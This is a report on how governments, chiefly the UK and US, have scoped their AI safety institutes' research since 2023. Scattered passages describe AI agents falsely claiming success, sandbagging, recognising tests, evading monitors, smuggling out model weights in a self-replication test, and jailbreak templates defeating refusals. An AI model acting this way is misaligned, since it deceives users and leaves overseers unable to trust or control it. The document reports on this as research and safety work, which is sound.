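# How far governments let their AI safety institutes do research, 2023 to 2026

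## What a research mandate is

An AI safety institute's research mandate is what its government permits and equips it to investigate. These institutes are technical bodies that governments set up to study the risks of advanced AI. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Japan, Singapore, Canada, South Korea and others followed, and the European Union gave similar duties to its AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act. All these bodies deal with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, but their mandates differ. Some are allowed to look for the causes of dangerous behaviour and try out remedies, while others test models and write guidelines, or rely on research done elsewhere.

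### How the institutes arose

The UK institute began in April 2023 as a £100 million government taskforce on foundation models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. Safety was one of several aims. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* also promised "sovereign" national capability and wider use of AI in public services. The taskforce reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. When its chair, the entrepreneur Ian Hogarth, arrived in June, the ministry had one frontier AI researcher among roughly 1,500 civil servants. By September the taskforce's aim had narrowed. The first progress report from the renamed Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) described its mission as building a research team inside government that could evaluate risk at the frontier, so that AI companies would not be "marking their own homework".

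On 1 and 2 November 2023 the UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave the new body the taskforce's safety research and evaluations. The taskforce's other two jobs, finding uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening national capability, stayed with the ministry. The institute has been called the AI Security Institute since February 2025.

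The American announcement came in the same week, just after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) assigned the new institute to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards. The institute would lead the evaluation of the most advanced models, help develop standards for safety and testing, and provide testing environments for researchers. Unlike the British paper, the announcement had no separate heading for foundational safety research, so the two governments had diverged from the first week. The US institute has since changed its name twice, to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in autumn 2026.

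Japan opened its institute in February 2024. On 21 May, at a second summit in Seoul, ten countries and the EU agreed to link their institutes. In the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the leaders declared only a "shared ambition" to develop an international network, though people often date the network from that day. It formally launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Kenya had joined by then, but Germany and Italy, which had signed in Seoul, were not members.

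Under the network's founding documents, each government could decide what its own institute would do. The Seoul signatories praised institutions that carry out "research, testing, and/or developing guidance". The accompanying declaration, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Government, 2024), also mentions "supervisory bodies", a phrase broad enough to include a regulator such as the AI Office. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) then listed research among its priorities, to be pursued "in line with our mandates". A country could therefore join without letting its institute do research. In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator.

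### The marks of the first institutes

The most widely used description of these bodies comes from *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. It groups the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave" and says all three are technical government institutions that focus on the safety of advanced AI rather than AI in general and have no regulatory powers. The paper argues that lacking regulatory power was an advantage because it spared small expert teams the bureaucracy and political disputes that come with enforcement.

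Several bodies that people call AI safety institutes lack one of the marks. The EU AI Office enforces a law and has responsibilities well beyond advanced models. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, by the think tank CFG, says the office is not an AI safety institute because the Commission added the institute's duties to an office it had designed for the AI Act. Singapore adapted an existing centre for digital trust, which according to CFG has to balance safety against innovation and the adoption of AI. Araujo and colleagues doubted whether China's AI Safety Network belonged in the group because it has so little government involvement.

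The AI Office still belongs in the comparison because it has an AI safety unit, evaluates models, and represents the EU in the international network. Excluding it would also leave out one of the more interesting choices a government has made, to attach research to enforcement.

### Four kinds of work on one risk

"Research" covers several activities that governments permit separately. One risk, that an AI agent deceives its user, is enough to show how they differ. For example, an agent asked to repair a computer program might fail but report that the repair worked. This kind of deception has been on the agenda since 2023, when the UK government included the ability to deceive human operators in its list of things to test.

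**Evaluation** means testing an AI model to see what it can do or how it behaves. An institute could give the model several hundred programs that nobody can repair and count how often it claims to have repaired them. The result is a rate, say 8%, and somebody else has to decide whether that is acceptable. The UK government said in 2023 that its institute would not run evaluations as pass/fail tests or declare any system safe.

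**Standards work** means writing agreed methods, definitions and guidelines that others use to build or test AI systems. Without them, two institutes might run the same test and get different results because one allowed the agent fewer attempts or counted only outright lies. For example, the network's first guidance for outside evaluators, which the UK's AI Security Institute presented in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), covers how to choose a benchmark, keep results comparable and draw out a model's full ability, and what logs to keep. Araujo and colleagues distinguish developing a standard, which most institutes do in some form, from setting one, which turns guidelines into rules that are often enforceable. The UK institute placed itself on the developing side in October 2026. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*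 (2026) offers practices that could later inform formal standards and states that it does not seek to mandate them.

**Mitigation research** looks for ways to reduce a risk, while evaluation measures it. For the lying agent, researchers might build a second model that compares the agent's report with the record of its actions, then measure how many false reports this monitor catches and how many honest ones it flags by mistake. In a related example from April 2026, researchers at the AI Security Institute found that the phrasing of a user's input affects how sycophantic a model is, meaning how much it tends to tell users what they want to hear. Users and developers can change that phrasing to try to reduce sycophancy.

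**Alignment research** is research into making AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend. In this example, the researchers would ask why the agent lies. Perhaps its training rewarded reports of success whether or not they were true. They would then change the training and check whether the agent admits failure even when no monitor is watching. Because this reduces a risk, alignment research is a branch of mitigation research, but it tries to change the model's own behaviour, whereas a monitor only catches the results. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the think tank CSIS, instead divides the field into assurance (understanding why a model behaves as it does), robustness (keeping it reliable in adverse conditions) and specification (designing it to produce the intended results). Alignment research as defined here is mostly specification, but it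 also involves a good deal of assurance.

The four also need different equipment. An institute can often run an evaluation through the same interface that paying customers use. Alignment research usually requires staff to train models or examine their internals. A government that permits it therefore has to supply computing power, and must either negotiate deeper access with companies or use models whose internals are public.

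Inventing new tests falls on the border between research and evaluation. Suppose the agent has learned to recognise impossible repair jobs as tests and behaves honestly only then. Somebody has to invent a test that the agent cannot tell from ordinary work, and then show that a low score on it reflects honesty. That takes hypotheses and experiments, and it may fail. In 2023 the UK government listed such work under research, as "improving the science of evaluations", separately from running evaluations. This report applies the same distinction to every country, counting the invention of a test as research and the running of a finished one as evaluation. But this kind of research is still about measurement, so an institute whose government limits it to testing and standards can do plenty of it without being allowed to look for ways to fix the behaviour it measures.

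### The five parts of a mandate

A research mandate has five parts, which vary independently: the functions written in the founding text, the funding, the staff, the right to publish and the legal basis. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a comparison of countries, therefore scores separately whether a country has a national research body, whether it has dedicated funding, and whether it has published an official risk report since 2024.

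Written functions are the part of a mandate that is easiest to compare and overrate, and they change over time. Six months after an announcement about standards and testing, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* added a plan to "perform and coordinate technical research".

The duration of funding matters as well as its size. The UK government promised in 2023 to continue its institute's annual funding to the end of the decade, provided the need for it continued. The US centre had $10 million for 2024/25 and depended on Congress for each further year. The UK institute could therefore reasonably plan a three-year study of how models come to deceive, while the US centre would risk losing its funding partway through.

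Staff means people who can do the work, so the taskforce counted its researchers' years of experience in frontier AI rather than its headcount. The AI Security Institute (2024) reported more than 30 researchers about a year after Hogarth found one in the ministry.

Every institute withholds some findings, so the right to publish has to be defined carefully. In 2026 the Canadian institute argued for maximum transparency about evaluations and, in the same piece, for withholding details that could help an attacker, such as test data on chemical or biological hazards. An institute has the right to publish if it makes this judgement itself. If an outside official can block its findings because they are embarrassing or diplomatically awkward, it has no such right, or has it only as long as the official allows. This affects the research too, since other scientists cannot check or build on results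 they never see.

One purpose of the legal basis is to protect the institute and its functions if the government changes its mind. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* traces the US centre to a presidential direction in support of an executive order, and a later president can revoke an executive order without Congress. In October 2024, companies including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI asked Congress to establish the centre in law. The UK institute also has no basis in statute. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) says this makes it less resilient, noting that political rather than technical decisions have changed its scope.

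The second job is to secure access to models. Under the AI Act, the AI Office can demand information from model providers, while the UK institute has to ask. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House asked the leading companies to withhold new models from the UK institute until American agencies had reviewed them. Access resumed after 17 days, during which the institute still had its charter, budget and researchers but no assurance of seeing the newest models.

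An invented case shows how the parts combine. The country of Arvenia founds an institute, and the first line of its charter instructs it to conduct research on the risks of advanced AI. Eight of its nine staff are policy officials, and the ninth is a programmer on loan from a university for a year. Parliament has earmarked the budget for conferences and for translating foreign guidelines. The programmer reads that a popular model falsely claims to have finished tasks, and wonders whether it does so more often in Arvenian. She has no computing budget and only an ordinary customer account, so she sets 40 tasks by hand and finds six false claims. She cannot tell whether six is many, because she has no money to repeat the test in other languages, but she writes up the result. The trade ministry, which must clear all publications, is negotiating with the model's developer over a data centre and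 keeps the draft for five months. By then the developer has replaced the model and the programmer has returned to her university. A new minister reassigns her post to communications, which requires only a signed letter.

More money alone would not have saved the project, because the draft would still have stopped at the trade ministry. Conversely, an institute whose charter mentions only evaluation will still produce research if it has fifty researchers, steady funds and freedom to publish, because its staff will have to invent new tests.

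### Three ways of having one

A government can give its institute a mandate to do research itself, pay others to do it, or coordinate research that others are already doing.

In-house research, done by the institute's own staff, needs the most researchers, who are scarce, but it is hard to replace when the work involves secrets. The UK government argued in 2023 that only governments can run evaluations that touch on national security, since these require very sensitive knowledge. Funding outside research, usually through grants to universities and non-profit organisations, covers more topics than one team could. The institute needs fewer researchers, though still enough to judge proposals, and it gives up daily control of the work. Academic grantees may also be freer to publish than civil servants. Coordination requires the fewest resources. The US centre's consortium, for instance, brought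 together more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations to collaborate on safety research and evaluation. A coordinator can suggest a question, but it will go unstudied unless a member chooses to take it up.

Confusing these arrangements leads to contradictory descriptions of the same body. In 2024 CFG listed the Japanese institute's role as "R&D", while Araujo and colleagues reported that the institute had explicitly ruled out doing R&D. CFG counted work on evaluation design and possible standards as R&D. Araujo and colleagues expected the institute to get research and evaluations from its foreign partners. Both descriptions fit the word "research", but only the one by Araujo and colleagues shows who would do the experiments.

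The arrangements can also compete for staff within one institute, because the people who judge grant proposals are often those who would otherwise run experiments. For this reason, Cavanaugh and Camilleri advise the UK institute against becoming a research funder, arguing that it should not overstretch its technical staff, its most critical asset. By 2024, however, the institute was already running a grant programme. Its founding paper had provided for all three arrangements, with staff conducting research, supporting it elsewhere and convening outside researchers.

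## A broad research mandate: the UK institute

The UK institute's mandate comes from a command paper, a policy document that ministers present to Parliament but that has no legal force. The government published it in November 2023 and updated it in January 2024. The institute's mission was to minimise "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. To do this, it would evaluate advanced AI systems, drive foundational AI safety research, and pass information between governments, companies, researchers and the public.

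### The wording on research

The institute's research function was to "drive foundational AI safety research" by starting exploratory projects and bringing together outside researchers. The government explained that "system evaluations alone are not sufficient" to make AI safe, because there may be fundamental limits to what evaluations can reveal about risk and because governing AI takes more than assessing risk.

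The government's examples of possible projects included tools for governing AI, such as techniques for finding bias in training data and methods of checking that a developer complies with the rules. Other projects would improve evaluations, for instance by dealing with testers' tendency to underestimate what a system can do. The institute could also work on the systems themselves, under the heading "novel approaches to safer AI systems". It might study how training on data from other AI systems affects models, or look for ways to weaken the filter bubbles that personalised assistants create.

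The institute would take up this last kind of work only where other researchers had left a promising direction underexplored. In principle, this steered it away from anything that companies or universities already did well. But the government named nobody else to judge what counted as underexplored, so the institute still had a good deal of choice.

The institute could research mitigations from the start. The UK government defined AI safety as the "understanding, prevention, and mitigation of harms from AI", and its plans for evaluating safeguards say that staff will also research possible mitigations. The plans do not use the word "alignment". The closest they come is a plan to test for loss of control, meaning that people can no longer effectively constrain what an AI system does. Under that heading, one sentence mentions AI systems that people use to create more powerful AI systems. Three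 years later, the institute's directors wrote a letter to the prime minister mainly about this use of AI.

The government also left the institute free to adjust its activities within its mission, and described the three functions as initial. The institute could therefore move into alignment later without a new founding document. A government could also use this flexibility to narrow the institute's work.

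The limits on the institute's mandate concern enforcement. It is not a regulator, does not decide what the government regulates, and is not responsible for whether a company releases a model. The government promised it priority access to the AI Research Resource, a national supply of computing power that includes the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol. The government paid for the institute out of its research and development budget.

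### What the new name dropped

In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, describes the change as a turn from bias and misinformation towards cyberattacks, fraud and biological weapons made with the help of AI. The institute no longer covered bias or freedom of speech, and it started a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

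This was a real loss for work on bias. In 2023 the government had said the institute would evaluate biased outputs and systemic discrimination, and might build tools to detect bias in training data. Freedom of speech had never had its own heading. The closest subjects in the founding paper were disinformation campaigns and AI's effects on democracy.

The institute continued its other research on society, such as its work on how AI manipulates and persuades people. In 2025 it also began studying how society copes with the spread of AI, including people's overreliance on it and disruption of the labour market. It kept researching loss of control, and its alignment research grew after the change of name.

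The institute's new name used "security" in a different sense from its founding paper. In the paper, AI security meant protecting AI systems from attackers who want to disrupt them, damage them or steal information about them. An institute for security in that sense would have had no reason to study why a model deceives its users. Under the new name, security covered protecting the country from what AI systems might do, whether criminals direct them or they act on their own. Loss of control is a security risk in this sense, but discrimination in a hiring program is not.

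### From measuring risks to reducing them

The month after it was renamed, the AI Security Institute announced that it would do more to reduce the risks it had been measuring. *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* attributes this decision to AI becoming more capable faster than anyone was finding ways to make it safe. After a year spent mainly on building evaluations, the institute would now "conduct and fund technical research mitigating those risks". It was hiring for three teams, on safeguards, control and alignment, and had just set up a Challenge Fund with grants of up to £200,000 for academics and non-profit organisations.

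The safeguards team works on protecting against the misuse of AI, and the options depend on who holds the model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for suspicious requests, limit the strongest versions to vetted users and fix weaknesses as they are found. Almost none of this is feasible once a developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, because anyone can copy the model and retrain it until it stops refusing harmful requests. Researchers working on such models therefore have to look for protections that survive retraining, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data, or for ways to make society more resilient to misuse.

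The other two teams deal with loss of control, where the danger comes from the AI system itself. One approach, called control, is to restrict and oversee systems that might be working against their users. The institute expected this to become unreliable once systems were capable enough. After that, safety would depend on alignment, which means making systems that do not try to cause harm. The institute divided alignment into smaller problems, including how to reward a system correctly for work that people cannot judge efficiently, and how to prevent small errors left over from training from adding up to a pattern that works against people's intentions.

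In May 2025 the AI Security Institute published a full programme, *Our Research Agenda*. It separates research on risks from research on solutions and describes the work of 11 teams. The institute prioritised risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, and solutions that a government-backed organisation was best placed to deliver.

| Team | Part of the agenda | Question |
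|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Risks | How much could AI help people attack computer systems, and what could developers do about it? |
| Dual-use science | Risks | How could people misuse AI systems that are very good at science? |
| Criminal misuse | Risks | What help does AI give criminals beyond what they can already find online? |
| Autonomous systems | Risks | Can models get round the measures meant to control them, and do they tend to try? |
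| Societal resilience | Risks | How are people and businesses adopting AI, and what large-scale risks does this create? |
| Human influence | Risks | How can AI manipulate, persuade or deceive people? |
| Science of evaluations | Risks | How far can anyone trust measurements of what AI can do? |
| Capabilities post-training | Risks | What is the most a model can do when experts draw out its full ability? |
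| Safeguard analysis | Solutions | How well do protections against misuse work, and how could they be better? |
| Control | Solutions | How can developers prevent harm from a system whose aims they cannot vouch for? |
| Alignment | Solutions | How can developers keep AI systems from attempting harm, beginning with making them honest? |

Eight teams work on risks and three on solutions, but the division is not strict. The cyber team, for example, assembles sets of harmful and harmless requests that developers can use to decide what a model should refuse. The autonomous systems team looks for ways to catch sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do.

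The institute left the dual-use science team's work out of the agenda, apart from a short description of the risk, and said that its work was too sensitive for it to publish all its methods and objectives. The omission is not surprising, because details in this area could be most useful to someone planning an attack. But it means that outside scientists can judge the alignment research much better than the biological research.

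In 2023 the institute's mission was to avoid surprises. By June 2026 its mission statement had changed, and the AI Security Institute summed up its work on the government's website as "We conduct research and develop and test mitigations."

### How the alignment team works

The alignment team's programme is the least like the work of a testing body. The team begins with honesty because a deceptive system can hide its other faults, and because an honest one could help with other alignment research. According to the AI Security Institute, the researchers work backwards from a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. They sketch the argument that would show a model to be honest, then treat each step that nobody can yet support as a research problem.

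Many of these arguments depend on what the team calls an asymptotic guarantee. This is a proof that a model will have some property, such as giving honest answers, if its training has converged (roughly, settled down). The proof does not show that training will converge in this way. A model learns from the rewards for what it tries, so if it never tries the best behaviour, it may settle on a worse one. The team therefore also studies how to make a model explore enough during training, and runs experiments to test whether the theory applies to real models.

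A good example is debate, in which AI systems argue about a question too hard for a person to answer directly, and the person judges the argument. Debate works only if the honest side can expose a false argument in a reasonable time. Theorists have found that a dishonest system can sometimes produce an "obfuscated" argument in polynomial time that an honest one would need exponential time to refute. For example, if building an argument of *n* steps takes *n*² units of work and refuting it takes 2ⁿ, an argument of 50 steps would take 2,500 units to build and about a million billion to refute, so the judge would have to decide long before the honest side had finished.

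In 2025 the team was optimistic that it could solve this problem, though it thought a solution might need strict assumptions, which it would then try to relax. It also wanted to allow for judges who make systematic mistakes. Even a working method might keep a model honest only on average, and a single dishonest answer can cause harm when the stakes are high. One simple remedy would be to combine many answers so that nobody acts on any single one.

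Some of this work is pure mathematics, and none of it involves testing a finished product. It also has no obvious end date, which makes it unusual work for ministry staff.

### The Alignment Project

The institute also pays others to do alignment research. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, an international fund that started with £15 million and offered grants of up to £1 million. According to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects.

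The average grant was therefore about £450,000 (£27 million divided by 60), more than twice the Challenge Fund's maximum grant. Individual grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million.

The institute has 15 partners in the project:

- The public and research bodies are the Canadian institute, whose part in the fund belongs to Canada's own arrangement, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), Australia's AI Safety Institute, and two British funders, UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency.
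- The companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services.
- The philanthropic and private funders are Schmidt Sciences, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Halcyon Futures, the Safe AI Fund, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy.

Researchers in any discipline from computer science to cognitive science could apply. Besides money, the project can offer more computing power than universities usually have, and private funders can invest in alignment methods with commercial prospects. Members of the institute's alignment team help shape projects and give feedback during the work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri worried about this use of scarce staff when they advised the institute against becoming a research funder. But an adviser who does alignment research every day is probably more useful to a grantee than one who only manages grants.

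The institute also works closely with the industry. It evaluates models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and both companies support its largest research programme. Their support goes to outside researchers, so the institute's evaluators do not depend on it for their salaries. Still, a government body that wants to publish an unwelcome result about a company might prefer not to be its partner.

The project is closed to applications. The institute has said it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. The first round funded alignment research by more than 60 groups without committing the government to a second round.

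### Research beyond testing

Some of the work by the UK institute's technical staff goes beyond testing models, which these permissions allow but don't guarantee. The institute had more than 100 technical staff by the time of the Alignment Project.

The clearest case is the April 2026 study of sycophancy. The researchers measured how sycophantic each model was, as an evaluation would, but they also looked at a possible cause, the phrasing of the user's input. The safeguards team also wrote a paper on the fundamental limits of defending services that let customers retrain a company's model on their own data. That result concerns a type of defence rather than any one model. A developer who reads it can stop relying on the defence alone, which may be more useful than learning that one product failed a test.

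AgentHarm, which the AI Security Institute presented at a machine-learning conference in 2025, falls on the border between research and evaluation. The institute describes it as a set of harmful tasks for AI agents, which act through software instead of only answering questions. It tests whether agents accept such tasks and whether they remain competent after someone defeats their safeguards. Leading models complied surprisingly often even when nobody tried to trick them. Simple templates that an attacker could adapt to many tasks were enough to get round the remaining refusals, and the agents kept their abilities and could carry out harmful plans of several steps. The institute designed the test as research and now also uses it, with some tasks that it keeps secret, to evaluate models before release.

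The autonomous systems team did something similar for self-replication, the ability of an AI system to copy itself across the internet. The researchers divided this ability into smaller skills and wrote 50 tasks to cover them. In one task, the model being tested has to smuggle out a copy of some model weights while doing a legitimate job, without a second model detecting it. This lets the institute track how the separate skills develop before any system can self-replicate.

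The human influence team designed a chat game in which a detective has to work out the gender of another player, who is instructed either to tell the truth or to lie. People and an AI system can each play either role. Over repeated rounds, the researchers can compare how well the AI system lies and how well it recognises lies, without harming the participants.

The autonomous systems team also worries about a model that does something forbidden so rarely that a test is unlikely to catch it. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 runs, a test of 200 runs has a 98% chance of missing it (0.9999 to the power of 200). In a service with a million runs a day, it would happen about 100 times a day. More testing would help but soon gets expensive, so the team wants to find better ways to bring out rare behaviour.

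### How much of the work is evaluation

Evaluation and the research needed to do it well probably make up most of what the AI Security Institute publishes. Its posts from late April and early May 2026 were a typical mixture. One reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. Another covered an evaluation of whether models would sabotage safety research. A third presented the sycophancy study, the only one of these projects that was mainly about reducing a risk. A fourth announced a partnership with Microsoft on evaluating dangerous capabilities, testing safeguards and making society more resilient.

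Four posts are a small sample, but the agenda supports the same conclusion. The cyber team alone had built more than 80 automated evaluations by May 2025. Two of the 11 teams exist only to improve measurement, and the safeguards team, though on the solutions side, spends much of its time attacking safeguards to test them. Outside observers also know the institute mainly for its tests. When Cavanaugh and Camilleri listed its successes in November 2026, they named the dozens of vulnerabilities it had found by evaluating models before release, the evaluation tools that non-profit organisations had adopted, and its recruitment of technical experts, but no mitigations. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) likewise opens its account of the institute's work by describing how staff got AI systems to help with chemical and biological weapons and with cyberattacks.

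An evaluation of a new model takes a limited time and gives ministers an answer they can use, while an alignment method may take years and never work. The institute also has to test models when companies finish them, whatever else its staff are doing. The number of publications is therefore a weaker sign of its broad mandate than its decision to keep researchers on problems that it doesn't have to solve for any upcoming release.

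### New money and a new task

The institute's duties grew again in autumn 2026. Ministers announced on 12 October, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models and working with the National Cyber Security Centre on how the government should respond to incidents involving AI agents. Such incidents could spread faster and more widely than the emergencies governments usually plan for. The founding paper does not mention this operational work.

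On 24 October the chancellor, John Healey, announced an extra £120 million for the institute, more than the £100 million that launched the original taskforce. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) describes the purpose as understanding the capabilities and risks of AI through testing and research, and "developing technical standards to ensure risks are mitigated". The announcement does not specify how many years the money covers, so the size of the annual increase is unclear.

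The reference to standards is new. In 2023 the government spoke of supporting greater standardisation in evaluation, but standards were not one of the institute's three functions. They are now a stated purpose of its largest funding increase, alongside testing and research. Alignment is not named. This is weak evidence that priorities have changed, since it comes from one sentence in a press release and "research" can easily include alignment. Still, a minister who wanted to publicise the institute's alignment work had a good opportunity to do so here.

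The same announcement gave some related work to other bodies. A new AI Biosecurity Lab will receive £100 million to detect and track biological threats, and a separate £65 million will go towards stronger surveillance and medical countermeasures. The government also promised £60 million for a National Cyber Shield and £70 million for a centre that will use AI to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. These projects protect against attacks regardless of who carries them out or which model they use, which leaves the institute to concentrate on the AI systems themselves.

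### The letter of November 2026

On 29 November 2026 the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. The Prime Minister's Office published the four-page letter the next day under the institute's name (AI Security Institute, 2026). That afternoon Burnham read two passages aloud to a parliamentary committee, and the MP who had questioned him posted the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

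In the first passage, the directors wrote that "AI companies are now using AI to build their next models" and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They said it was highly uncertain how far this would go and whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement, a process known as recursive self-improvement. In the second passage, they concluded that if development continues as it is going, AI could improve faster than people's "ability to oversee and control" it, though they called this highly uncertain too.

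The directors were equally blunt about alignment in their letter. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes them telling Burnham that nobody yet knows how to make sure a model "consistently acts as its developers intend". They added that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that they saw "significant limitations" in current methods. The institute had been saying much the same since the spring of 2025, when it began to expand its alignment research. In the letter, the directors gave the prime minister a reason to continue that research and admitted that it had not yet solved the problem.

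Much of the evidence came from the companies. *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a post on the German blog ai-monitor, summarises the figures. OpenAI estimated that for each day one of its researchers works, they direct AI agents through almost six eight-hour days of work, up from half a day at the start of the year. Anthropic reported that AI leads 26% of its research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. About 30,000 agents work at once on Anthropic's internal platform. Its automatic monitoring flagged about 100,000 records of their activity, and people looked at about 50 of them.

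GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, recognised that it was being tested in 85% of runs, although the institute's testers had tried to disguise the tests. Such recognition makes sandbagging possible, which the autonomous systems team had begun to study in 2025. One remedy the team was investigating was to monitor a model's written reasoning for signs that it knew about the test. The letter gives some reason for caution about remedies of this kind. When GPT-6.2 Astra monitored another model, it missed 19% of known violations, but it missed 51% when it could also read that model's reasoning.

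The AI Security Institute released its *Technical primer* for general readers on the day the government published the letter. The primer describes a feedback loop in which more capable AI does more research, and that research produces more capable AI. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and progress could slow down as well as speed up. But if it speeds up, dangerous capabilities could emerge before anyone has measured them or tested a remedy. This would also be a practical problem for the institute, because its evaluations and alignment research take time.

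The letter served the third function set out in the founding paper, passing on information. Prime Minister Burnham used its findings to introduce four principles for the G20, the group of major economies that the UK was about to chair. One of them would let independent experts check how AI developers manage risks, possibly from inside the companies. He had already decided to put AI at the top of his G20 agenda, and he announced the letter's publication himself. Because the warning supported his plans, its release is only weak evidence that the institute could publish one that conflicted with them.

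## A standards and evaluation mandate: the US centre

The US centre's mandate comes from three short texts by the Department of Commerce, which includes NIST. In November 2023 the department made the centre responsible for standards and testing. It added research in May 2024. In June 2025, under a new president, it kept some of that research but tied it to national security and the needs of industry.

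### Standards first, then a science of safety

In November 2023, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced plans for standards on safety, testing and the authentication of AI-generated content, the last so that people could tell whether a picture or recording came from a machine. The centre would also provide testing environments where outside researchers would "evaluate emerging AI risks and address known impacts". Addressing impacts is the closest the announcement comes to mitigation.

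The U.S. Department of Commerce's strategic vision of May 2024 was more ambitious. It was based on two principles, that beneficial AI depends on AI safety and that AI safety depends on science. The first of the centre's three goals was to advance the science of AI safety. The second was to develop, demonstrate and spread safety practices, and the third was to support the institutions and communities working on them.

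The department seems to have used "science" to mean mainly measurement. It wanted to overcome the lack of standard metrics for frontier models, immature methods for testing and validating them, and poor coordination within the US and between countries. It did not name a shortage of remedies as a problem. The UK government, by contrast, had already looked beyond measurement when it gave its institute a research function.

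The vision did include mitigation, as the centre would write guidance on evaluations and "risk mitigations". This is standards work, because the centre can write such guidance by collecting and recommending what developers already do. Finding a new remedy takes experiments. The plan to "perform and coordinate technical research" allowed such experiments, since the department did not limit the subject of the research, but it did not ask for them.

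The centre's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, put more weight on reducing risks. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*, she said in March 2024 that the vision for the institute centred on reducing models' risks, with a focus on watermarks that distinguish synthetic from real content.

### The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic

The centre's clearest permission to do mitigation research came from its memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on 29 August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes them as the first of their kind between the US government and industry. Each company would give the centre access to its major new models before and after release. The centre and the companies would jointly research how to evaluate the models' capabilities and risks, and "methods to mitigate those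 risks".

The centre also planned to work with the UK institute to suggest safety improvements to both companies. Test results could then lead to changes in a model without any regulation. For example, if testers found that a model would help plan a cyberattack when a user claimed to be a teacher, they could tell the developer and test the model again once it was fixed.

But the arrangement gave the centre little independence in mitigation research. The memoranda were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*), so either company could withdraw. In the same announcement, NIST still described the centre's own task as developing testing, evaluations and guidelines.

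The centre's output from this period fits that summary. NIST's list includes a pre-release model test that the centre ran jointly with the UK institute, and a second public draft of guidelines. The centre had just over a year between the strategic vision and the next rewriting of its mandate, which left little time to start a research programme and finish anything.

### The six functions of June 2025

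On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced the centre's first change of name, to CAISI for short, and a new set of functions. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) made it industry's main point of contact in the government for "testing and collaborative research" on harnessing and securing commercial AI. The centre would stay inside NIST. Its six functions were to:

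- write guidelines and best practices for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards;
- make voluntary agreements with AI developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons";
- assess the capabilities of American and adversaries' AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems, and the state of international competition in AI;
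- look for security vulnerabilities and malign foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors (hidden means of access or control) and other covert, malicious behaviour;
- develop evaluation methods and carry out evaluations with other parts of the government, including the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies;
- represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, and help ensure US dominance of international AI standards.

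Four of the centre's six functions involve evaluation, and the other two involve standards. Nextgov identified the task of opposing foreign regulation, which is diplomatic work, as new. This task replaced a plan to cooperate internationally on the science of safety, although the centre remained a member of the international network.

The table compares the functions that bear on research.

| Function | 2023 and 2024 | June 2025 | Result |
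|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating advanced models | Potential and emerging risks | National security risks, above all demonstrable ones | Kept, but narrower |
| Helping to develop standards | Safety, security and testing | Voluntary standards, with guidelines on security | Kept, but narrower |
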